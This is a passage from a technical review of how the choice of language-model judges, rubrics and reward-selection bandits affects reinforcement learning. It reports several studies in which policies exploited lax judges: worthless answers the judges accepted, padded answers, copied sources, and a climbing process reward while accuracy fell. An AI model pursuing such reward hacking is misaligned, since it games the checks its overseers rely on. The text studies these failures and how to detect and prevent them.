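Lyu and colleagues also sorted the problems by difficulty. The original model solved the hard ones in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy problems.

Early in training, the judges accepted about 14.7% of the worthless answers on hard and easy problems alike. But an accepted answer got a larger advantage on hard problems, because the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers there, compared with 61% to 67% on easy ones. GRPO's formula gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one. The gap would still be large without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

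This fits the prediction that speed favors lax judges on hard tasks, and for a related reason. Under the idealized rule, a kind of answer spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers overall. A flaw that the judge accepts 40% of the time spreads when the judge accepts 20% of all answers and dies out when it accepts 65%. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this difference, the adjusted measure separated exploited from unexploited flaws slightly better, scoring 0.993 instead of 0.974, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

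The experiment measured exploitation, not how fast each judge's score rose, so it does not show that scores rise faster under the laxer of two judges. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources. Still, scores probably do rise faster under the laxer judge. A policy that switches to a worthless answer that the judge accepts 90% of the time can raise its score from about 0.2 to 0.9 without solving anything. Under a judge with no such flaw, the score can rise only if the policy learns to solve problems that it initially solved about 17% of the time.

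### When a longer trial makes the choice worse

The higher the exposure, the sooner exploitation began. The relation that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the main runs is

step at which exploitation begins ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

The formula gives step 144 for an exposure of 1.92, the lowest that led to exploitation in the main runs, and step 67 for an exposure of 4. In the six follow-up runs, exploitation began even sooner than the formula predicted, between steps 40 and 60.

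A 30-step trial would therefore mostly have compared honest progress, while a 150-step trial would have counted exploitation as progress. In the earlier example with a strict and a lax judge, by contrast, a longer trial led the team to the strict one. The wrong answers that the lax judge accepted were common from the start, whereas the flaws in this experiment start out rare and take time to spread. A team that doesn't know which situation it is in cannot choose a trial length that is safe in both.

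A trial that catches one exploit may still miss a more important one. In three of the six follow-up runs, a second flaw spread after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The judge accepted this second flaw more often than the first.

### More lenient judges that trained better policies

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that the most lenient judge does not always train the worst policy, though the results above could suggest that it does. They kept the judge models and rubrics the same and changed only how they asked for a judgment. They trained two Qwen models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the results. Each change produced 16 comparisons between trained policies.

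| Change to the judge | Effect on its verdicts | Effect on ties between answers | How the trained policies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Mixed, and less accurate with GPT-OSS-20B | Fewer in all 8 settings | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Verdict before the written critique instead of after | More accepting of both met and unmet criteria | No consistent effect | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 |
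| All criteria in one request instead of one at a time | Less accurate in 7 of 8 settings, and the small judge more accepting | More in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 6 of 16 |

Graded scores helped most with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though they lowered the judge's accuracy in all four settings and raised its false-positive rate in three. A scale from 0 to 10 can separate an answer that narrowly fails a criterion from one that fails it completely. GRPO gets no training signal from tied scores, so the benefit of breaking ties can outweigh some loss of accuracy.

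Asking for the verdict first made the judges more lenient, and again the policies usually improved. With the small judge, this format was best in seven of eight comparisons and tied for best in the other. The third format in this test left out the critique. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that starts with a critique may write a faulty one and then follow it. Leniency also doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. A judge that accepts more unmet criteria may also accept many more met ones, and progress depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates.

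Putting all the criteria in one request also made the small judge more lenient, but this time the trained policies were better in only three of eight comparisons. Both changes raised the judge's false-positive rate but had opposite effects on training, which is strong evidence that leniency is not harmful in itself.

A selection rule based on ties or reward variance would have done fairly well here. It would have selected graded scores and rejected the combined requests, which were usually the right choices, and it would not have consistently favored either order of verdict and critique. The experiment supports this conclusion only for modest differences between judges. Many of the gains were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the final grader belonged to the same model family as one of the judges. The grader also used rubrics, so it could not penalize faults they left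 out.

### Five judges with the same rubrics

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps under each of five judge models, with the same rubrics and essentially the same instructions. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini graded the test, although it was also one of the five judges. They later had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, regrade most of the answers.

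| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Average answer length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7 | not reported | 1,610 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | 3,016 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 31.0 | 29.0 | not reported |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2 | not reported | 4,742 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 4,260 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | 3,869 |

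The choice of training judge changed the score by up to 4.3 points, while training under the worst judge added 3.9 points to the untrained model's score. But the best judge depended on the grader: GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 were nearly tied when GPT-4o-mini graded, and DeepSeek-V3.1 led by 2.4 points when GLM-5.3-Flash did. An additional policy trained under GPT-4o lost 5.1 points in the regrading, the largest drop. A team that evaluates its trial runs with one of its candidate judges therefore gives that judge, and perhaps related models, an advantage.

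The lengths come from a 1,000-prompt subset on which Liu and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters. For the policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B, 97% of answers reached 4,000 characters, compared with 4% for the untrained model. The cutoff lowered this policy's score to 20.8, below the untrained model's 26.6. On the full test, with a much higher limit, it had scored well above the untrained model. Much of the extra length appears unnecessary. When the team added a length penalty to the training run with GPT-4o-mini, the answers shrank by more than half and the score on the subset rose slightly, from 29.6 to 31.4.

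GPT-4o-mini was also a lenient judge. In further runs, it rated 25,600 answers alongside a newer DeepSeek model. The two disagreed strongly on about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. In one case, it gave 4.99 out of 5 to an answer that contradicted an essential criterion.

GPT-4o-mini's leniency did no obvious harm in 100 steps of training. Even when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the policies, the one trained under GPT-4o-mini came second among those trained under a single judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, policies trained under GPT-4o-mini averaged 40.0% over five runs, and those trained under DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 34.5%. The difference may be partly luck, since it nearly disappeared when the team retested one policy per judge with the answer choices in ten different orders.

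Liu and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 into one reward, weighting each judge by its confidence. Two versions of this reward reached high scores earlier in training than the rewards based on whole-number ratings. The version that excluded answers on which the judges strongly disagreed reached 36.4 on HealthBench, the best result in the study. The version that kept those answers reached 33.0, lower than either judge alone. In this small test, a fast early rise therefore did not distinguish the best reward from a poor one.

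### The same lenient judge over a longer run

GPT-4o-mini did worse in longer training. Mahmoud and colleagues used it as their weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as their strong one in otherwise identical runs. The earlier figures on newly credited criteria that the panel of leading models rejected came from the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, and the table adds the other three runs.

| Judge and subject | Share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
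|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

On HealthBench, the medical policy trained under GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint and was still improving. The decline under GPT-4o-mini came only after step 200, which may explain why the same lenient judge did well in the 100-step runs. A policy can learn a good deal from a weak judge before the judge's errors dominate. However, the two studies used different models and settings, so their step counts are not directly comparable.

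GPT-4o-mini's own score did not reveal the reversal. In every run, the training judge's score was highest at or near the final checkpoint, even when the panel's score had peaked long before. A selection rule based on the judge's score would therefore keep favoring the judge it had chosen. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge with the panel but did not analyze which judge's score rose faster, so their study does not show which one a speed rule would have picked.

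The errors behind these figures were mostly ordinary misreadings. In about 36% of them, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some. In 35% it credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted something related but not specific enough. The mix was nearly the same for both judges, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in much the same way as the main 7-billion-parameter policy.

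### Flaws in the rubric that no judge can fix

A strict judge can enforce only the criteria in its rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when not given it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

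The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out, so a policy can earn most of the credit by adding material. This could also explain the very long answers that Liu and colleagues saw under GPT-OSS-120B, which was among the judges that agreed most closely with the panel in the other study.

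A better judge still reduced the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini to 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. These figures come from a single training run per judge and subject, and language models supplied all the ratings. They still matter for reading the other rubric experiments, because if the measure of success uses the same kind of rubric as the training reward, even a well-designed comparison can pick a judge whose policy people would like less than the original model.

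### Rewards that rise much faster than accuracy

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to comparing speeds in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images of charts. Under a reward that checked only the format of the answer, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Accuracy rose 0.17 units for each unit of reward, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 under rewards that checked the answer itself. A rule that compares increases in reward would count a unit of either kind as equal progress.

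Adding checks to a reward did not always reduce hacking. In a second task, models decided whether a request about an image was safe to answer. When Yao and colleagues added a keyword check for visual evidence to a reward that already checked the answer, the share of outputs that their evaluator classed as hacking rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at all four model sizes. On the chart questions, using a model to check the evidence against the image lowered the share from 10.0% to 8.5%. This result is weaker evidence, because the same model was both the training judge and the final evaluator.

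The same study also varied the training method while keeping the reward fixed. The reward was given only for one exact phrase, and when a reward is that bad, faster training mainly leads to faster hacking. With the 2-billion-parameter model, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. Across model sizes, the evaluator classed 67% to 68% of outputs as hacking under RLOO and 48% to 53% under GRPO.

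### Falling accuracy in content moderation

A judge's score can also rise while accuracy falls. *AdaptEvo* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) trained a model to apply a platform's moderation rules to posts. The outcome reward measured whether the decision matched a human reviewer's label. For the process reward, a language model used a rubric to score the steps leading to the decision.

In two diagnostic runs of 60 steps, the average process reward climbed to nearly 0.98 while the outcome reward fell. The first run used a Qwen model as the process judge, and its outcome reward fell from 0.569 to 0.455 between the first and last twelve steps. The second used Kimi-K3 with a simplified rubric, and its outcome reward fell from 0.615 to 0.464 over the same interval. Both rewards improved in a third run that used Kimi-K3 without the simplified rubric, so the choice of judge model alone does not explain the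 difference.

Wan and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with hacking of the process reward. They caution that the curves cannot show whether the judge, the rubric or something else caused the pattern, because the runs started from different policies and used different rubrics. Whatever the cause, a speed-based rule that used only the process reward would have ranked the two failing runs as successes.

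Their main experiment gives a reason for caution about short trials, even those that use an independent measure. They trained the same model in three ways and tested it without extra guidance on posts from a later period, when the rules had changed. The untrained model chose the exact label in 53.3% of cases.

| Reward | Accuracy after 10 steps | Accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, all posts | 54.5% | 51.9% |
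| Outcome reward, only posts with well-supported labels | 55.1% | 52.9% |
| Mix of outcome and process rewards, depending on how well supported the label is | 54.1% | 55.2% |

The mixed reward ranked last after 10 steps, but after 60 it was the only one of the three still ahead of the untrained model. Meanwhile, training reward had risen under both outcome-only methods. The differences at step 10 are small and each row is a single run, so the early ranking may be noise. Either way, a team that chose after 10 steps would have rejected the reward that did best at step 60.

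### The missing experiment

A direct test would apply a selection rule to several judges of known leniency, pick the one with which training improves fastest, and measure the gold reward after full training with that judge. The parts for this test already exist. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a testbed that adds chosen biases to rubric judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to track the outcome, where every 20 steps a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers as the training judge.

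Mathematics problems with an answer key would be the simplest place to start, since the key supplies the gold reward. Researchers could build six judges from it:

- one that makes no errors
- two that accept 20% or 40% of wrong answers at random
- two that accept the same shares of wrong answers, but always those with a common feature
- one that accepts a single kind of worthless answer that the policy rarely writes

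The researchers would train the same starting policy to completion under every judge, on hard and on easy problems, with several random seeds. The first part of each full run can serve as the short trial, so no extra training would be needed. They could then apply several rules for choosing a judge to the same runs, such as the largest rise in score after 50 or 150 steps, the largest reward variance before training, or the largest early rise in accuracy on separate problems. For each rule, they would report how the gold reward under the chosen judge compares with that under the best judge and under a judge picked at random.

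A main run in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues took 4.8 hours on one graphics processor. At that scale, testing six judges at two levels of difficulty with three seeds would take about 170 hours. This would test each rule on only six choices, one for each combination of difficulty and seed, so a convincing test would need more. Twenty seeds would give 40 choices and take about 1,150 hours.

Such a test could refute the earlier predictions about hard and easy problems and about random errors. It would also show whether the judge with the rare flaw looks harmless in short trials and attractive in long ones. If a rule that picks judges by how fast scores rise did nearly as well as using the best judge, even on hard problems, the main worry about choosing judges by speed would be much weaker.

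## Training systems that choose among a fixed set of rewards

Several systems choose among rewards automatically during training, and each needs a number to compare the candidates. In some, the number comes from the training loss, which depends on the judge's own verdicts. In others, it comes from a separate measure of success.

### Bandits and learning progress

Most of these systems treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payoffs. Each play reveals only that machine's payoff, so the gambler has to divide the plays between trying new machines and returning to the one that has paid best so far. Regret is the total payoff lost compared with playing the best machine every time. In reward selection, each machine is a candidate reward and each play is a short stretch of training. The designer decides what counts as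 the payoff, and the algorithm optimizes that number whether or not it reflects quality.

A contextual bandit also receives information about the current case before it chooses. It can learn, for example, that one judge suits mathematics and another suits creative writing.

Researchers used learning progress as a payoff before they used language models as judges. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) used a bandit algorithm to pick the next training task and rewarded it for learning progress, such as the fall in loss after training on an example. A model trained this way spends little time on tasks it has mastered or cannot yet learn.

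Choosing tasks by learning progress is fairly safe because each task has its own correct answers. A bad choice wastes time, but a falling loss still means the model is getting closer to those answers. Choosing a judge this way is riskier because the judge determines which answers count as correct. If the loss falls faster under one judge than another, the first judge's verdicts may just be easier to learn.

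### LASeR's payoff

For each batch of prompts, LASeR picks one of four reward models, each with 7 billion parameters. Its bandit algorithm, LinUCB, predicts each model's payoff from a numerical summary of the prompts, adds a bonus for models it has little data on, and picks the model with the highest total. LASeR then uses the chosen model's scores to form pairs of preferred and rejected answers from the policy, and trains the policy on those pairs.

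The payoff is the negative of the training loss after the policy has trained on the batch, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For one pair of answers, the main part of the loss is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

where m is proportional to how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when m is zero and approaches zero as m grows. Nguyen and colleagues interpret a low loss as a sign that the reward model gives informative and consistent rankings.

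This number depends only on the reward models and the policy. Suppose one candidate always ranks the longer answer higher and another always ranks the correct one higher. Making answers longer is the same change on every prompt, so each batch makes the next one easier. Correctness depends on the details of each problem, so what the policy learns from one batch helps less with the next. If m has reached 2 under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second, their losses are 0.13 and 0.47, and the bandit favors the length-based candidate.

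Random errors have the opposite effect. If a judge picks the wrong answer in 20% of pairs at random, the policy cannot predict which pairs those will be, so its average loss on new pairs cannot fall below 0.50. LASeR's payoff is therefore lower for a noisy judge but not for a consistently wrong one, even though policies can exploit only consistent errors.

Picking a reward model often can also raise its payoff. All four reward models train the same policy, so each time LASeR picks one, training tends to move the policy toward that model's preferences, which lowers the loss the next time it is picked. On reasoning tasks, the loss also includes a term that is low whenever the policy already assigns high probability to the preferred answers. A reward model that scores the policy's usual answers highly can then earn a high payoff even if the policy learns nothing from it. Nguyen and colleagues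 similarly warn that the bandit may wrongly favor a reward model built from the same language model as the policy.

### How well LASeR worked

Despite these concerns, LASeR did well in its published tests. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of reasoning questions with known answers and measured accuracy on separate test questions, so the measurement does not rely on the reward models' scores.

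| How training used the reward models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning on human-written answers) | 71.83% |
| Average score of all four | 73.65% |
| One at random for each batch | 74.74% |
| The leaderboard's top model throughout | 74.87% |
| Each in turn, in a fixed order | 74.95% |
| The best of the four in hindsight | 75.13% |
| Pairs on which the four agreed most | 75.41% |
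| LASeR | 76.32% |

In five repeated runs, LASeR's standard deviation on each benchmark was below 0.3 points. All the runs used the same test questions, so this figure leaves out the error from having a limited number of questions, which adds a standard error of about 0.7 points to each average. Comparisons between methods on the same questions are more precise, so LASeR's 1.6-point lead over random choice is probably real. LASeR also trained about twice as fast as the ensemble that averages scores, because it runs only one reward model per batch.

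Some evidence suggests that better reward models received higher payoffs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two reward models kept the highest payoffs as training went on. These two also produced the best policies when used alone, with accuracies of 73.1% and 73.2%, compared with 71.1% and 68.9% for the other two. Among these four candidates, the better reward models were the ones whose preferences were easier to learn.

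### What the robustness tests rule out

Nguyen and colleagues tested LASeR with unreliable rewards in three ways. First, they added random noise to the reward models' scores. At a noise level of 0.3, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.55 points with LASeR and by 1.6 points when training used each reward model in a fixed order. Next, they replaced the reward models with automatic measures of reasoning quality and added measures that correlate poorly with human ratings. Accuracy fell by 0.13 points with LASeR and by 2.15 points with the fixed order. Finally, they added up to four weaker reward models to the original pool, and LASeR's accuracy hardly changed.

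These tests suggest that moderate noise or a few uninformative candidates are unlikely to ruin the selection. Random noise raises the loss, so a bandit that minimizes loss should cope with it. A measure that correlates poorly with human ratings may be just as hard for the policy to learn as a noisy one. But none of the tests added a candidate that was both wrong and easy to learn, such as a judge that always prefers the longer answer, so they provide little evidence about how the bandit would handle one.

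Another appendix test seems to count against independent measures. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the loss with a payoff based on the answer key, equal to the correctness of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Average accuracy fell to 73.87%, below random choice. They do not explain why. One possible reason is that the payoff is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, so many pairs provide no information about the judge. The result also fits the earlier finding that a judge's accuracy is a weak guide to how well it trains a policy, since the payoff graded the judge's verdicts rather than the policy's improvement.

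LASeR may not need to keep updating the bandit that chooses its reward models. Nguyen and colleagues trained the bandit on general user requests, froze it, and used it to pick reward models for the reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was 76.24%, almost the same as with continued updates. Freezing the bandit stops the policy's latest training from influencing which reward model the bandit picks next.

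### Human labels as a starting point

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) describes BayesianRouter, a system that adds information from human labels before training begins. It uses about 50,000 pairs of answers for which people had marked the better one. The system records which of four reward models agreed with the human choice on each pair, and trains a small language model to predict which reward model will be most reliable on a new pair.

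During training, BayesianRouter chooses a reward model for each pair by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each reward model's expected payoff, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the model with the highest draw. This way, it still tries models whose payoffs are uncertain. The distributions start out centered on the predictions from human labels.

The payoff that updates these distributions is again based on the training loss. It equals the average loss in the batch minus the loss on the pair in question. Human labels therefore determine only the initial estimate, and how long their influence lasts depends on how much weight the system gives that estimate. With Wu and Lu's settings, the initial estimate counts as much as 50 observations if every pair has a numerical summary of length one pointing in the same direction, and a single batch has 64 pairs.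 In practice pairs differ, so the labels' influence lasts longer for unusual pairs, but nothing renews it as the policy changes.

Wu and Lu also used a simulation to measure the quality of the choices directly. They replayed 2,939 pairs with known human verdicts and counted how often the selected reward model agreed with the humans. The table shows these results beside those from full training runs, where GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those of the untrained starting model.

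| Method | Correct verdicts in the simulation | Win rate on open-ended requests | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.48% | 58.39% | 73.46% |
| LASeR | 85.54% | 60.50% | 74.00% |
| BayesianRouter, loss only | 85.68% | 60.99% | 74.37% |
| Best single reward model for each column | 87.65% | 61.86% | 74.53% |
| BayesianRouter, human labels only | 87.92% | 61.61% | 74.68% |
| BayesianRouter, both | 88.23% | 63.23% | 75.66% |

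In the simulation, choosing by loss was about one point better than choosing at random and two points worse than always using the best reward model. Human labels accounted for most of BayesianRouter's advantage. Adding the loss to these labels raised the share of correct verdicts by 0.31 points, or about nine pairs. Adding the loss helped more in full training, but the standard errors of the individual figures there are about 1.7 points for the 805 requests and 1.2 points for the 1,319 mathematics problems.

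In Wu and Lu's tests, LASeR again beat random choice but did not beat the best single reward model, although it had done so in its own paper. Wu and Lu used different reward models and a different policy, and they were testing a competing method. They also report that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches, which they attribute to scarce data and similar prompts. The self-reinforcing payoff could also contribute.

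In a further experiment, Wu and Lu computed the loss under all four reward models for the same pair and gave the selected model a payoff of 1 if its loss was no higher than the average. This raised the share of correct verdicts from 85.68% to 87.72% without any human labels, because comparing losses on the same pair removes differences in difficulty between pairs. But each pair has only two possible verdicts, and the one with the lower loss is the one the policy has already moved toward. The payoff therefore measures agreement with the policy's recent learning. On ordinary answers early in training, that learning was usually right. If the policy has started to exploit a reward model, the same payoff will favor whichever models reward the exploit.

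### Comparing rewards by task success

Robotics researchers can choose a reward by a better measure, which is how well the robot performs its actual task after training. That task often gives too little feedback to learn from, as when a simulated hand earns a reward only for turning an object to the right position. Researchers therefore train the robot on a shaping reward, which also gives credit for intermediate steps.

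*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) selects shaping rewards from a set of candidates that GPT-4 writes as computer programs. Each candidate has its own copy of the policy, so training with one does not affect the others. In each round, a bandit algorithm picks one candidate, trains its policy for at most a hundredth of a normal run, and measures the policy's success at the task. A candidate whose own score is easy to raise gains no advantage unless success at the task rises too.

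The best of the bandit algorithms they tried tracks each candidate's regret, which here means the gap between the task success of an ideal policy and that of the candidate's current policy. It starts by assuming that all candidates accumulate regret at the same low rate. When a candidate's results fall clearly short of the best one's, the algorithm doubles that candidate's assumed rate and picks it less often. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every candidate's total regret is at most

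6d × √(n + 1) + 5c × √((n + 1) × log(K × log T / δ))

Here n is the number of rounds in which the best candidate has trained, d is that candidate's total regret divided by √n, K is the number of candidates, T is the total number of rounds, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and c is a constant. Any candidate's regret is therefore at most about six times the best candidate's regret while it learns, plus an allowance for measurement noise.

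The proof assumes that one candidate's cumulative task success, after any number of rounds, is at least as high as every other candidate's after the same number. It also assumes that this candidate's average success keeps rising. These assumptions exclude a reward that starts slowly and overtakes the others later, which is when short trials are most misleading. The proof also shows only that no other candidate gets more than one round more than the best one, so with 16 candidates the best one is guaranteed only about a sixteenth of the training.

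The guarantee does not depend on the task measure being right. If a developer measured success by a lax judge's score, the proof would still hold, and the system would efficiently find the reward that raises that score the most.

On six simulated robot tasks, ORSO matched or beat rewards written by human experts. At the largest training budget, its task success was 56% higher than that of a system that trained every candidate for the same length of time. In a check that is rare in this literature, Zhang and colleagues fully trained policies under each of 96 candidate rewards for a task in which a four-legged robot has to run, using five random seeds per reward. The best reward scored 10.24, and candidates further down the list scored around 5. ORSO's selections in separate runs included the best reward and the fifth best, which scored 9.77. With a sound measure of success, partial training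 was enough to find very good rewards among many poor ones.

### What task success can miss

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used task success to select rewards written by GPT-4. It generates 16 rewards at a time, trains a policy with each, and prompts GPT-4 to improve on the most successful one. With five rounds and five restarts, it can test up to 400 rewards per task. Its final rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

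The best of 400 candidate rewards probably owes some of its score to luck. Ma and colleagues removed much of this selection bias by training five new policies with each final reward and reporting their average score. Some bias remains because each policy's score is the highest of ten measurements taken during training. They evaluated the human-written rewards the same way, so the comparison is less biased than the absolute scores, but taking the maximum still favors rewards with more variable results. ORSO returns the policy with the best measured result, so that policy's score has the same selection bias unless the developer tests it again.

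New runs cannot correct a task measure that leaves out something people care about. Eureka's task measure for a simulated humanoid was how fast it ran. Ma and colleagues asked 20 people to compare the gait from Eureka's best reward with the gait from a reward that GPT-4 had revised in response to written human feedback. A large majority preferred the second gait, which was slower but looked safer and more stable. The reward that ORSO selected for its humanoid has the same limitation. It gives credit only for speed toward the target, whereas the expert-written reward includes terms for posture and effort.

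Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that qualities such as a "nice" gait are hard to turn into a task measure. They suggest using a vision-language model as the evaluator or learning a measure from human preferences. Either would extend the method to more tasks, but reward selection would again depend on an evaluation that can be wrong.

### Adjusting weights by progress toward a target

A system can use several rewards at once and change their weights, instead of picking one at a time. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *JudgePanel* with a method called AdaReward. The policy they train is a 14-billion-parameter judge model that writes out a discussion among several imagined evaluators, then decides which of two answers is better. Its four rewards measure whether the verdict is correct, how good the discussion is, how efficiently the model uses discussion, and whether the format is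 right.

Each reward has a target, such as 0.95 for correctness. Every five training steps, AdaReward compares the average reward with its target and updates the weight. For a reward below its target, the rule is

new weight = 0.3 × old weight + 0.7 × old weight × (1 + 0.5 × gap)

where the gap is the target minus the current average. If correctness averages 0.75, the gap is 0.2 and its weight rises from 5 to 5.35. Above the target, a smaller factor of 0.1 replaces 0.5, so the weight falls slowly.

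This method does nearly the opposite of choosing by speed. A reward that rises quickly soon reaches its target and loses influence relative to those that lag. A reward that is easy to exploit would therefore lose influence as the policy exploits it. The danger is a reward that stays low because it is faulty. If its gap remained at 0.2, its weight would grow by 7% per update until it approached a fixed cap, which is 10 for correctness. Training would then put the most weight on the criterion the policy was least able to satisfy, regardless of why the policy was failing.

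AdaReward is well protected against exploitation because three of its four rewards check the final verdict against human labels. Only the format reward does not depend on correctness, and its weight cannot exceed 4. Qian and colleagues found that adaptive weights raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on one labeled benchmark and from 85.0% to 87.5% on another. They do not report a run with the weights fixed at the values AdaReward eventually reached, so the gain may come as much from better weights as from changing them during training.

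### What published systems can show

These reports are a favorable sample, because a research team that builds an automatic selector and finds that it picks worse reward models has little reason to publish it as a new method. The candidates were favorable too, because Nguyen and colleagues, and Wu and Lu, took their reward models from leaderboards that score them against known preferences, which removed the worst ones before the bandit made any choice. Nguyen and colleagues also state that LASeR needs at least one reward model that correlates positively with human judgment on each prompt.

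In both papers, choosing among four reasonably good reward models by training loss beat choosing at random, and the final tests included questions with answer keys. A speed-related rule therefore does not automatically lead to bad outcomes. But both papers mainly report how good the policy was at the end. Neither reports how often each reward model scored the policy's own answers correctly during an adaptive run, so the results do not rule out that a reward model gained influence by scoring bad answers highly while better ones kept the final average up.

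Recording this would require no new labels for tasks such as GSM8K, because the answer key already shows which of the policy's answers are correct. Researchers could add to LASeR's pool a reward model that always ranks the longer answer higher. They could then count how often the bandit selects that model and, as training continues, compare the reward the bandit receives for selecting it with the accuracy of the model's rankings.

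## Training systems that rewrite their scoring criteria as they learn

A system that picks from a fixed pool can use only the judges its developers put there, and all of them may become less useful as the policy changes. Several newer systems write new scoring criteria during training, usually by having a language model read the policy's latest answers. Developers cannot test these criteria in advance, so the rule for keeping or discarding them matters a great deal.

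### How a fixed rubric goes stale

GRPO provides no training signal from a prompt when all the answers to it get the same score, which happens more often as a policy learns to satisfy its rubric. Suppose the policy writes eight answers per prompt and the rubric has one pass/fail criterion. If each answer has a 50% chance of passing, all eight get the same score less than 1% of the time. When the chance of passing reaches 95%, this rises to 66%. The tied answers may still differ in important ways that the rubric doesn't measure.

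*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a policy trained for 120 steps with fixed rubrics. With checklist scoring, the average score rose from 0.878 to 0.945 over training, and the share of groups in which every answer tied rose from 19% to 53%. With continuous scoring, the average also rose, but the share of tied groups fell from 50% to 34%. How quickly a rubric stops distinguishing between answers therefore depends partly on how the judge turns the criteria into numbers.

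In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 32,653 groups of answers from their own training runs and found exact ties in 24.5%. In 95.5% of the tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, near the top of the scale. Such a tie may mean that all the answers are good, or that the judge is too lax to notice what is wrong with them. New criteria can help if the judge is too lax, but if all the answers are good, they may only separate answers that are equally good.

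### Why spread does not show direction

A new criterion can break ties between answers without making the reward better. Suppose seven of eight answers to a medical question give the correct dose, and four use headings. Scored pass/fail, the dose criterion has a standard deviation of 0.33 across the answers, and the headings criterion has a standard deviation of 0.5. A rule that keeps the criterion with the widest spread would therefore choose headings over the correct dose.

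Changing a criterion from rewarding headings to rewarding their absence reverses its effect on the gold reward but leaves the spread of its scores unchanged. Spread therefore cannot show whether the answers a criterion scores higher are better.

### Keeping the criteria with the widest spread

Reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics (RLER) is a prominent system that ranks criteria by spread. In *DR Tulu*, first released in November 2025, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes long reports with citations.

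Before training, RLER searches the web for each question, and a language model uses the results to write a set of criteria that stay in force throughout. Each training step then adds and removes others:

1. The policy writes several reports on the same question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the sources behind them and the existing criteria, and writes new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths that the existing criteria miss, and negative ones describe common faults.
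3. GPT-4.1-mini scores every report on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. RLER deletes the added criteria on which all the reports scored the same. It ranks the rest by standard deviation and keeps a fixed number from the top.

The negative criteria can penalize reward hacking as it appears. For example, if a policy raises its citation score by copying retrieved text word for word, a new criterion can penalize the copying.

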